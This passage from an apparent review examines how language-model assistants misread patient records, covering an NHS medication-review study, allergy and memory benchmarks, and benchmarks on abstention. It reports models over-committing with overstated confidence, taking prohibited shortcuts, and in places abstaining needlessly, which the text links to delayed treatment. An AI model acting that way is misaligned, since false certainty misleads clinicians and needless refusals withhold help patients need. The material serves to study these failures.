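Neither the record nor the model's medical knowledge is reliable in every case. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on conflicts between a model's knowledge and the text it receives, found that methods that always follow the text perform very poorly when the text is wrong. A method that relied on the model's memory gained nothing when the text was right. The paper proposes weighing the two by how reliable the text is likely to be, but this works only if the model already knows something about the subject.

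The right balance between relying on a patient record and relying on what a model learned in training would differ from one sentence to the next. The model should rely on the record for whether the patient takes aspirin, but its training provides some information, possibly out of date, about whether aspirin prevents first heart attacks.

### Keeping patient facts and guidance apart

An assistant can avoid choosing one source for everything by separating the two kinds of statement in its answer. If Mrs Doyle's clinician asks whether she should still take aspirin, the answer could have three parts:

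- **Her record:** A 2012 care plan recommends daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. Apixaban is on her current medication list. The notes supplied do not mention a heart attack, or show whether she still takes the aspirin.
- **Current guidance:** The relevant recommendation in its original wording, with the organisation that issued it, the country and the year of the edition.
- **The mismatch:** The care plan is older than the recommendation, and no note gives a special reason for aspirin in her case.

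Each entry in a patient record needs more than a date. *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026) describes storing each patient fact with its status, onset, certainty and source. An assistant with access to those fields could distinguish "aspirin, recommended in 2012" from "aspirin, taken daily according to the patient last week".

The answer should show the year of the guidance's edition next to the date when the software last checked for a newer one. The country also matters because guidelines differ between regions as well as over time. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) builds test questions from both kinds of difference, and keeps only differences that would change a clinical decision. Quoting the recommendation word for word should also reduce the omissions that Zeng and colleagues found. If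 the guidance comes from the model's training and not from a document, the answer should make that clear, since models are very unreliable at identifying which recommendation applied at a given time.

ChatEHR's current instructions would usually rule out the second part. None of these studies tested whether clinicians make better decisions with answers in this form, and a longer answer takes more time to read. But this form would show the lung patient's lower oxygen target next to the usual one, with the date and author of the note that set it, so the clinician could check whether the doctor chose it on purpose.

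## How misread records lead to inappropriate treatment advice

A misread entry harms a patient when somebody prescribes, stops or continues a medicine because of it. Mrs Doyle's two anticoagulants show why no simple rule prevents this. Two entries for similar drugs can mean that a doctor switched the patient and forgot to close the old prescription, or that no single tablet has the right strength and the patient takes one of each. The medication list may look much the same in both cases, but the first patient should take only one drug and the second needs both.

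### Five routes to harm

- The assistant treats a condition that the patient does not have, or no longer has. If Mrs Doyle never had atrial fibrillation, "continue apixaban" gives her a risk of bleeding and no benefit.
- It restarts a medicine that somebody stopped on purpose. Coded data often show that a prescription ended but not why, so a deliberate decision can look like an oversight.
- It stops one of two prescriptions that together make up the dose, and the patient is then undertreated.
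- It doubles a medicine after a switch. For Mrs Doyle, that would mean taking warfarin and apixaban together.
- It misses an allergy or another contraindication, meaning a reason not to give a drug to a particular patient. Amoxicillin for her next chest infection would be an example.

Missing an allergy differs from the rest because it can easily happen when the entry is correct and in full view.

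### A medication review of 277 NHS patients

The most detailed evidence on how misread records lead to inappropriate treatment advice comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on the coded records of real patients. The data covered 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, with a median of 666 general-practice entries each, but included no clinical notes.

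The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It received each patient's history in date order and had to list the medication problems, cite evidence for each and propose a specific action. It could not look anything up. The task did not specify which medicine to examine, so it was broader than answering a clinician's question about one drug.

In the prompt, Normand and colleagues told the model to check whether each problem was current or resolved, and warned it that doctors often prescribe duplicates on purpose to reach a dose. But they also required decisive advice, so "Stop diltiazem" counted as an intervention and "Review cardiac medications" did not. They wanted to avoid a system that only tells people to seek medical advice, though they acknowledge that this wording may have made the model overconfident.

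They chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000:

- 100 met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are fixed rules for risky prescribing, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer.
- 100 met none of the indicators but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent activity.
- 100 came from the other patients who met none. The system had flagged half of these for action and had not flagged the other half.

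The team excluded 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277. The sample heavily over-represents complicated patients, so the results are not rates for the general population.

One experienced clinician, who had no part in building the system, then graded its output at three levels. The clinician checked whether the system flagged a problem in a patient who had one (level 1), identified all the problems correctly (level 2), and proposed the right action (level 3). A case had to pass one level to reach the next.

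| What the system had to do | Patients assessed | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: flag a patient who needed a change | 206 | 206 (100%) |
| Level 2: identify all the problems correctly | 206 | 121 (58.7%) |
| Level 3: propose the right action | 121 | 71 (58.7%) |
| Flag nothing when no change was needed | 71 | 59 (83.1%) |

The system's output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), even though its 100% sensitivity and 83.1% specificity make it look nearly ready for use. Of those 130 patients, 59 needed no change. Among the 206 patients who did need a change, the system got everything right for 71, or about a third.

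In 57 of the 85 cases that failed level 2, the system listed real problems alongside false ones, and in the other 28 it missed something. A clinician reading a list that mixes the two would have to work out which items to ignore, which makes a perfect detection rate less useful.

### What went wrong

Normand and colleagues found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
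|---|---|---|
| Acting on uncertain information without checking it | 51 | Telling a woman to stop the contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, which might have ended |
| Applying a guideline without allowing for the patient | 49 | Restarting heart medicines in a very frail woman |
| Misunderstanding how British care works in practice | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths as a mistake |
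| Getting facts about drugs or guidelines wrong | 25 | Claiming that Monomil XL, a heart drug, contains clopidogrel |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it over several weeks |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so the team concludes that giving models more medical knowledge, through search tools or extra training, would leave most of the problem unsolved. That seems right, though the exact split depends on how some failures were classified, which is debatable. For example, 12 of the 23 failures in the last row involved acting before gathering information, which is also the main failure in the first row.

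The average performance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines but 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Fixed rules also did not always account for context. The clinician agreed that action was needed for only 51 of 73 patients flagged by the safety indicators.

### Restarting what somebody stopped

One patient was a frail woman of 80 with heart failure, coronary heart disease and long-term kidney disease. Nine months earlier she had come off aspirin, a statin, a beta blocker and an ACE inhibitor (a drug for blood pressure and heart failure). The system treated each missing drug as an omission and recommended restarting all four.

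Advice to act on missing preventive medicines could be good for a fitter patient, but the clinician judged that withdrawing them was appropriate end-of-life planning for this woman. The clinician was also inferring the reason for the withdrawal, because the coded record did not include her goals of care. But the record did include her frailty, and the prompt included a specific instruction not to call for action over missing preventive medicines in very frail patients.

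### Two prescriptions for one patient

A 56-year-old woman was prescribed ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, as 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets. The system flagged this as a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Both entries were correct. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides, so the advice would have cut it by a third. The system made this error even though the prompt included a warning that tablet strengths may be combined to make up a dose. For another patient, who took perindopril as 2 mg plus 4 mg, the system proposed a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist.

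A 95-year-old man's record listed two ACE inhibitors, ramipril and quinapril, as active. The system warned that the combination could cause low blood pressure and kidney injury. The warning would have been appropriate if he had been taking both, but a free-text annotation explained that ramipril was a temporary substitute until quinapril came back into stock.

This is close to Mrs Doyle's case, because the list was misleading and the explanation was elsewhere in the record. The system was also right that the list needed attention. The danger is that a clinician might then stop the ramipril while quinapril was still out of stock, which would leave the man with neither drug.

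A change of dose can cause the same confusion. A pregnant woman of 30 had switched from venlafaxine, an antidepressant, at 150 mg twice a day to 225 mg once a day. The system added the old and new prescriptions together:

2 × 150 mg + 225 mg = 525 mg a day

The model then recommended stopping both, although the record noted that she was not taking them together. Following that advice would have left her without the antidepressant.

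A missing entry can also lead to a double dose. One woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin listed in her general-practice record, and the system recommended starting it urgently. People with type 1 diabetes cannot survive long without insulin, so she was almost certainly getting it from a hospital clinic, probably through a pump. A second supply could lower her blood sugar dangerously.

In another case, a 68-year-old man was taking 5 mg of apixaban twice a day, and the system advised a lower dose because of his kidney function. The guidelines required him to meet another criterion before the dose was lowered, such as being over 80 or weighing under 60 kg. If a model made the same mistake with Mrs Doyle, who is 74, she could have less protection against stroke, assuming she has atrial fibrillation.

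### How much harm the advice could do

An experienced clinician graded the harm each recommendation would probably cause if somebody carried it out unchecked. The study looked back at existing records, so no patient received any of this advice. The clinician graded 48.3% of the failures as causing no harm, 43.5% as mild harm and 7.5% as moderate harm, meaning extra treatment or lasting damage. One failure was potentially severe, and none seemed likely to cause death.

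In the severe case, a 76-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation and heart failure had recently started verapamil, which is contraindicated in heart failure. The system correctly identified this problem and recommended stopping the drug immediately, but it did not account for the fact that verapamil was controlling the patient's heart rate. The clinician would have considered safer alternatives and spoken to a specialist before stopping it.

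These grades are fairly reassuring for routine medication reviews, where most changes are to long-term treatment and there is often time to notice a mistake. Normand and colleagues point out that the grades may not apply to emergency prescribing.

### How far to trust the figures

The clinician saw the system's output before judging each patient, which could easily have encouraged agreement. To estimate the effect, the team ran the system ten more times on each patient. If it had flagged a patient the first time, it did so again in 96.4% of reruns. If it had not, it stayed silent in only 62.9%. Applying these rates to the clinician's verdicts gives the agreement to expect from a rerun:

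(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277 = 87.8%

The actual agreement was 95.7%, which is 7.9 percentage points higher than expected from the reruns. If the clinician had judged independently, the version on the screen should have agreed with the clinician no more often, on average, than the reruns did. The gap therefore suggests that some verdicts followed the output, and the team treats it as a minimum. The formula slightly overestimates the expected agreement because it assumes that the system originally flagged none of the 71 patients who needed no change, when it had flagged 12. Counting those 12 separately lowers the expected agreement to about 85%.

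This estimate covers only the yes-or-no flags, so it can't show how much the same bias inflated the 46.9%. The perfect sensitivity deserves the most caution, because a reviewer who starts from the system's list is less likely to notice a problem it left out, and no second clinician checked.

A clinician who asked the same question twice could also get substantially different advice. Across reruns with identical input, the gap between a patient's best and worst automatically marked scores averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

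The study's records lacked notes, which might have explained why the 80-year-old woman stopped her heart medicines. Full hospital records would probably have shown the insulin. But notes also contain copied diagnoses and old suspicions that could mislead a model, and this study could not test that risk.

Finally, gpt-oss-120b is well behind the best models of late 2026. The secure computing environment limited the size of model the team could run. They compared it with three smaller models, which all scored lower, but the comparison favours gpt-oss-120b because the marking key came from the clinician's comments on its output. Newer models would probably confuse fewer drug names, but it is harder to guess whether they would also check why a medicine was stopped before advising a patient to restart it.

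### Overlooking an allergy in full view

Newer models still overlook plain facts about a patient. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,547 multiple-choice questions based on prescribing decisions in MIMIC-IV. Each question gave the patient's background, including allergies, followed by events in hospital up to the decision. The model had to select all the drugs that doctors had ordered from a list that also included five wrong ones.

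Models from the GPT-5 series generated wrong options designed to look right to a careless reader. They wrote out the reasoning behind a real prescription, altered a step, and chose a drug that fitted the altered reasoning. For example, amoxicillin-clavulanate looks like a natural choice for a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy if the reader ignores the allergy. A physician who checked 95 of these options judged 97% clearly inappropriate.

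GPT-5 chose exactly the right set of drugs in 48.7% of questions, GPT-5.4 in 47.9% and Gemini-3.1-Pro in 46.1%. The paper's abstract gives 46.1% as the best result, but its results table shows higher scores. The marking was strict, since an answer that missed one drug out of several counted as wrong. The answer key assumes that the doctors' orders were right.

The individual mistakes show the safety risks more clearly than the totals do. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Two of Google's smaller models, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, together selected a drug from the patient's allergy list in 137 answers, about 4% of all their answers. The rate must be higher among questions that offered such a drug, but the paper does not report how many did.

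Chen and colleagues then reran those 137 questions with the allergy list repeated at the end of the prompt. In 117 of them (85%), the model no longer chose a drug the patient was allergic to. The models could evidently use the allergy information but had failed to use it when it appeared only earlier in a long prompt. This matters for the Louvain assistant, which puts active allergies at the start of every prompt.

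Repeating the list is an easy fix and probably worth adopting, but the test covered only answers that were already wrong, so it doesn't show whether the reminder would make models reject safe drugs. The test also left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro.

Sometimes the record contained evidence of a condition but did not name it. GPT-5.4 chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear from the body, for a patient whose creatinine was 2.3 mg/dL. The model had to infer poor kidney function from that blood result. Mrs Doyle's declining kidney function might likewise appear only as a series of test results. *MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) describes a similar problem with metformin, a diabetes drug. A model may correctly state that metformin is contraindicated in severe kidney disease, then fail to apply this when the disease appears in a messy patient record.

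Longer histories made the task harder for some models. Gemini-3-Flash's F1 score fell from 75.1 on decisions early in a hospital stay to 68.3 on late ones, while GPT-5's barely changed.

### Forgetting what a patient said months ago

An assistant that follows a patient over time also has to remember such limits between conversations. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI-written conversations covering a year in the lives of 20 invented patients with chronic diseases. Medical professionals checked the material. Each patient had about 100 sessions. The early ones established facts such as an allergy, a drug to avoid or a tight budget, and later questions depended on those facts.

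In a harder version, the team added about 200 sessions per patient on general health topics or relatives' illnesses. An assistant had to keep the patient's history separate from, say, a father's high blood pressure.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions that called for personal advice, all with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. ClinTraceBench also tested the memory systems Mem0 and A-Mem. Unlike them, Letta keeps the most important facts permanently in the prompt.

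| What GPT-5.1 used | Patient's own sessions | With unrelated sessions added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw conversations | 43.6 | 25.6 |
| Mem0 | 31.0 | 17.5 |
| A-Mem | 40.6 | 25.5 |
| Letta | 52.9 | 49.5 |

Letta scored highest and lost the least when the extra sessions were added. With Qwen3-235B, the model behind the Louvain assistant, its score fell from 59.8% to 56.0%. Keeping important facts always visible to the model seems to help here, as it did with the repeated allergy lists in RxEval.

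The scores for raw conversations were low partly because much of the patient's history did not fit. A year of one patient's sessions came to about a million tokens, but the test allowed the model only 128,000. The LLM judge also marked harshly. In a sample of these questions, it accepted only 58% of the answers that human reviewers considered correct.

A smaller test measured safety directly, with 87 questions about five of the patients. Letta, the only system tested, answered 60 correctly (69%), including 8 of 12 on contraindications and 7 of 12 on other personal limits, though these samples are small.

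When Wang and colleagues examined failures from Letta and two other systems, about 40% occurred because the search didn't return the necessary fact. In about 20%, the system used an outdated fact, and in about 18% it ignored something specific to the patient. The conversations they studied are tidier than hospital records and contain no copied notes, so we can't infer from them how often the same failures would happen with real charts.

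### What a perfect record would fix

Some of these failures began with a bad or missing entry. Others would happen even if every entry were complete and up to date.

| Advice | Problem in the record | With a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the pill because of an old pregnancy entry | No entry on how the pregnancy ended | Probably avoided |
| Start insulin in type 1 diabetes | Hospital supply missing | Probably avoided |
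| Treat two ACE inhibitors as taken together | Both marked active, with the explanation in an annotation | Probably avoided |
| Add old and new venlafaxine doses together | Old prescription still listed, with a note that she did not take both | Probably avoided |
| Restart four heart medicines | Reason for stopping missing | Less likely, but the model had already overlooked her frailty |
| Stop one of two ramipril strengths | None | Would still happen |
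| Stop amitriptyline without reducing it gradually | None | Would still happen |
| Give enoxaparin despite a heparin allergy | None | Would still happen |

Normand and colleagues did not divide their 178 failures in this way, and many can't be divided cleanly. The venlafaxine list, for example, was misleading, but the model also had the note that explained it. At least the 25 factual errors and the eight cases in which the system stopped a drug without tapering it or arranging a replacement would probably have occurred even if the record had been cleaned up. Asking the patient one question before changing anything could also prevent several of the failures that a better record would prevent.

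Training can also leave a model poorly informed about a drug's risks. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) found that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and that models follow the same pattern. Official American drug labels do not have this imbalance. An assistant could therefore read Mrs Doyle's latest kidney result correctly and still recommend an unsafe drug because it never learned that the drug is dangerous for people with failing kidneys.

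## Recognising when the record cannot settle the question

Some questions cannot be answered from the record, however carefully a model reads it. For example, Mrs Doyle's chart does not show which tablets she took this morning. In such cases an assistant should abstain, that is, decline to give a firm answer because the record does not support one. An assistant that gives a firm answer anyway over-commits. Prompts can encourage over-commitment, as the demand for decisive advice may have done in the NHS study by Normand and colleagues.

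### Missing facts and ambiguous facts

Sometimes the record lacks a fact that somebody could still find out. For example, Mrs Doyle can say which tablets she takes, and her pharmacy can list the ones it dispensed. The assistant should name the missing fact and suggest how to get it.

In other cases the record contains all the relevant facts, but they can still be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose Mrs Doyle's heart monitor had recorded a single 20-second run of irregular beats. One cardiologist might call it atrial fibrillation and another a run of harmless extra beats. Searching the record again would not help, so the assistant should refer the question to an expert and point them to the tracing.

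Confusing missing information with uncertain interpretation wastes time. A cardiologist can't tell from a tracing which tablets Mrs Doyle takes, and phoning her won't settle how to read the tracing. ChatEHR's system prompt gives instructions only for missing information.

### When a probable diagnosis justifies treatment

Doctors often treat a disease before they are certain of it. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm on average. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the original version, by Pauker and Kassirer. B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating a patient who does not. If the probability of disease is P, treating is worth this much more than not treating:

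P × B − (1 − P) × H

The result is positive when P is greater than H/(H + B).

With invented values of B = 10 and H = 30 for Mrs Doyle, the threshold is 30/40, or 75%. If her clinician thinks atrial fibrillation is 80% likely, treating at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. This is above zero, so the rule favours treatment.

But the rule assumes that no further test is available. Suppose the burden of a decisive test, including the delay, is 1 on the same scale, and the clinician then treats only if she has the disease. The expected value of that plan is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Testing first is better even though the probability is above the threshold, because it removes the one-in-five chance of giving her a risky drug she doesn't need.

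With these values, checking is the best choice when the probability is between 10% and about 97%. The burden of the check outweighs its expected benefit below that range and the harm it would prevent above it. Real tests, including heart monitoring, are less decisive, and *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas that allow for this. If the check found 80% of true cases and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people, it would be worth 5.1 for Mrs Doyle, and the range would shrink to roughly 26% to 90%.

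Copied notes can push a patient's probability out of that range. In the earlier calculation, counting Mrs Doyle's copied note five times instead of once raised the final probability of atrial fibrillation from about 17% to 98%. If a decisive check is available, it is warranted at 17%, but at 98% treatment is warranted without it. The double counting would therefore lead clinicians to skip the step most likely to expose the error.

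The values also depend on the patient. If Mrs Doyle fears a serious bleed twice as much, H becomes 60, the threshold rises to 86%, and the value of treating at once falls to −4. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the calculation should include such preferences. They also note that doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds seem implausible compared with what doctors actually do. An assistant doesn't need to show these calculations, but they illustrate why "she probably has it" is a poor reason for firm advice when an easy check is available.

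### An audit with four possible verdicts

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that a record cannot settle a question. A team led from the company Scale AI published the benchmark in August 2026. Clinicians wrote its 25 scenarios, each of which asks something an auditor might ask about a finished chart, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The team applied each scenario to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, for a total of 750 cases.

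An agent uses tools to search the record and can consult guidelines. It answers "Yes" or "No" if the record settles the question. Otherwise it answers "Indeterminate" and gives one of two reasons, "Lack of Data" or "Medically Ambiguous". In the CT scenario, the reason is "Lack of Data" if the chart has no kidney test from the 48 hours after the scan. It is "Medically Ambiguous" if the patient is on long-term dialysis, because the usual blood test no longer reflects how well the kidneys work.

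Medication reconciliation is the scenario closest to Mrs Doyle's problem. The agent compares the medicines a patient took at home, those given in the last 24 hours in hospital, and those on the discharge list. It answers "Yes" if it finds an important unintended difference, such as a long-term medicine that somebody forgot to restart. It answers "No" if the lists agree or if every difference is trivial or has a documented reason. If a list is missing, the case lacks data. If the record doesn't show whether a difference was deliberate, the case is medically ambiguous.

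On average, the tested systems got 66.0% of these cases right, with individual scores from 53% to 87%. Each score is based on only 30 cases, and the categories overlap. For example, when a heart drug is missing from the discharge list without explanation, an agent could call it an unintended omission or say that nobody can tell. A case labelled "ambiguous" may also have an answer that isn't in the record, since the doctor who stopped the drug may remember why.

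The team produced the reference verdicts by giving the full rules for each scenario to three agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three agreed on 556 cases. The team used the majority verdict for another 183, and clinicians judged the 11 cases in which all three differed.

Clinicians also reviewed a sample of 75 cases. They agreed with the reference in 64 of the 70 that had a majority verdict, including all 46 on which the agents were unanimous. But they worked from the agents' reports and did not search the charts themselves, so they could easily have missed anything that all three agents missed. Experts also disagree about such cases. Two clinicians who judged the same 25 gave different verdicts on 20% of them.

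### Accuracy, shortcuts and over-commitment

The team tested 16 systems, each combining a model with software that lets it use the tools. The systems' accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. The table shows seven of them. All columns are percentages except calibration error, which runs from 0 to 1 (lower is better).

| System | Correct | Correct without a prohibited shortcut | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Calibration error |
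|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 38.7 | 7.7 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 32.0 | 10.5 | 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 30.7 | 10.8 | 0.046 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6 | 64.8 | 42.0 | 7.5 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 0.256 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 10.5 | 0.191 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 65.3 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 14.0 | 0.187 |

For each scenario, clinicians listed shortcuts that an agent must not take, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Counting only correct verdicts reached without a shortcut lowered the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most and GPT-5.5 the least, but GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it also graded the shortcuts and helped set the reference verdicts. A panel of five models that graded the same work disagreed noticeably on 16% of the criteria.

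Across the 16 systems, between 21.3% and 55.3% of indeterminate cases were answered "Yes" or "No" (over-commitment), and between 7.3% and 16.5% of settled cases were answered "Indeterminate" (over-abstention). Every system had a higher rate of over-commitment than over-abstention, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that all 16 abstain too little.

The published rates imply that about 150 of the 750 cases were indeterminate, only about 27 of them because of medical ambiguity. Claude Opus 5 gave a firm verdict on 48 of those 150 and abstained on 63 of the other 600, so it abstained about 165 times in total, more than the reference called for. Gemini 3.1 Pro also abstained more than the reference, about 185 times, while MiniMax-M3 abstained too little, about 130 times. The bigger problem for the better systems is that they abstain on the wrong cases, so telling them to be more cautious may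 not help much.

### The untested fluid

In one case, a patient with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) was admitted with confusion caused by liver failure. Such episodes usually have a trigger. The question was whether the record contained one and whether doctors had checked for the other likely triggers.

The systems found real evidence, since the patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears toxins from the body and had abnormal blood salts and injured kidneys. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected, and nobody had taken a sample. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026), in a shorter article on the benchmark, call this infection the most dangerous trigger on the list. The reference verdict is therefore "lack of data".

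Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Twelve of them answered "Yes". They were right that a trigger was present, but this answered only half of the question. Seven systems said the infection had been ruled out, based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid.

GPT-5.6 Sol's response noted that an important candidate had not been checked, but its answer was still "No", with 88% confidence. The three systems with the right verdict met none of the scenario's criteria for a sound investigation, and one of them reported 0% confidence. The difference between "Yes" and "lack of data" matters little in an audit, but if the patient were still in the hospital, "lack of data" would be a reason to sample the fluid that day.

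### Stated confidence and repeated answers

An assistant could also express doubt by attaching a confidence level to each answer. This helps only if the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the confidence level can also determine whether an agent acts, asks the user or stops.

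Chatrath and colleagues measured expected calibration error. They sorted each system's answers into ten bins by stated confidence, and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers with 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

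The 16 systems had errors ranging from 0.046 to 0.262. The three Gemini systems had the highest errors and used only a few distinct confidence values. Errors of this size can change treatment. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence that Mrs Doyle has atrial fibrillation but is right in only 70% of such cases. Its stated confidence is well above the 75% threshold, while the true figure is below it.

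An assistant can have a low calibration error and still be unsafe. A system that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration for uncommon diseases, a problem that *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) describes in a review of earlier work.

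Clinicians might instead ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 of the cases. Average accuracy was 60.6% to 72.7%, but the share of cases that a system got right all three times was 8.3 to 12.6 points lower. In 13.5% to 20.9% of cases, a system gave the same wrong verdict three times. These repeated errors made up roughly half to two-thirds of all errors, so a consistent answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 72% more text at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, but its accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

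### Missing facts that do not matter

A patient's record nearly always lacks something, so an assistant that abstained whenever a fact was missing would hardly ever answer. The assistant needs to work out whether the missing fact could change the conclusion. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 medical scoring systems.

The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. If some facts are missing, a reader can work out the lowest and highest totals still possible. The record settles the question if both totals are on the same side of the threshold.

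Suppose Mrs Doyle does have atrial fibrillation. She is 74, so she gets no point for age. If her record shows heart failure and high blood pressure but has no entry for diabetes or stroke, her total is between 2 and 5, and she is at high risk whatever the missing facts are. If it shows high blood pressure and rules out heart failure, but still has no entry for diabetes or stroke, her total is between 1 and 4, so somebody has to ask about both.

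The test covered eight models, each only on the scores it could explain correctly. When given all the facts, they were right at least 93% of the time. When missing facts could change the result, GPT-5.2 recognised this in only 11% of cases with a basic prompt and 57% when it reasoned step by step. In 102 of the 125 errors made with step-by-step reasoning, a model had assumed a plausible value for a missing fact, for example that a patient with no recorded stroke had never had one.

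An extra instruction to choose "unable to determine" when unsure had mixed results. Compared with the basic prompt, it raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on undecidable cases from 64% to 86%, but lowered it from 81% to 62% on cases that the available facts settled. The paper calls this trade-off inevitable, which seems too strong, because Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on the undecidable cases and still got all the decidable ones right. With only 94 cases in total, small differences between models mean little.

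The same group then looked for the cause in *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026). They showed models pairs of short cases and asked which one contained enough information for a decision. They then added one relevant fact to the undecidable case that still left it undecidable. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%. GPT-5.5's rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, which could be chance. When the models answered without reasoning, irrelevant text had the opposite effect and made a case look less complete.

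Models therefore seem to treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that they have enough to answer. This could be a serious problem with long records, which contain many relevant facts about almost any question. It may also help explain why the models tested by Wang and colleagues abstained less often when given a patient's full history than when given only the last visit. But the cases in the pairs averaged only 41 tokens, and nobody has repeated the experiment with whole charts.

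### Models that rarely decline

Giving a model the option to abstain helps less than one might hope. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) presents MedAbstain, a benchmark made by using GPT-4.1-mini to remove key details from multiple-choice medical exam questions and adding an option to abstain. Adding the option increased models' uncertainty more than removing the details did. Qwen models were slightly less likely to abstain when allowed to reason before answering.

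Human reviewers thought abstention was right for 77.55% of a sample of the altered questions. The model abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where abstention was right, although 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages match a sample of just 49 questions, in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on 7, 5 of them correctly. The result is consistent with CliniCARE-Bench, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Exam questions also list the possible answers, whereas a clinician's question about a chart usually does not.

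Real hospital records produced a similar pattern. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had Claude models fill in a national heart registry from the charts of 25 patients. The researchers told the models to answer when confident and decline otherwise. The models declined 43 of 4,214 questions (about 1%). Accuracy fell from 96% on simple questions about medicines and events to 62% on questions about when something happened, yet the models declined only 4.9% of the timing questions.

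Two human specialists agreed on about 98% of the answers before discussing any differences, so the charts did settle most of the questions. The models should have declined because they could not work out the answer themselves. The timing result rests on only four registry questions, and two of the study's authors work for a company that does this kind of data extraction.

### The cost of abstaining too often

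Excessive abstention can also harm patients by delaying treatment or leading to unnecessary tests, some of them invasive. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. Some may have taken the abstention to mean that there was nothing to find.

Needless abstentions could also outnumber useful ones. About a fifth of the CliniCARE-Bench cases were indeterminate because the team deliberately looked for such cases. If the record failed to settle only 50 of every 1,000 questions in everyday use, an assistant with GPT-5.5's benchmark error rates would correctly abstain on about 31 of those 50 and needlessly abstain on about 73 of the other 950. Clinicians who found seven in ten abstentions needless would probably start to ignore them all.

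Better detection would help but is hard to build. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from medical documents. None of the signals its developers tried could show whether the documents contained the answer to a question. The developers also think clinicians must help decide what message the system shows when it abstains, because that depends on which decisions a nurse may make and which she must refer to a doctor.

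For Mrs Doyle, replying only "cannot determine" would in effect continue her apixaban, since she is probably already taking it. A better reply would state what the record settles, including the switch from warfarin and the date of her latest kidney result. It would say that monitoring found no atrial fibrillation, suggest asking her which tablets she takes, and refer the question of her heart rhythm to a cardiologist. Her clinician would still have to decide whether she stays on apixaban in the meantime.

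## Testing an assistant before deployment

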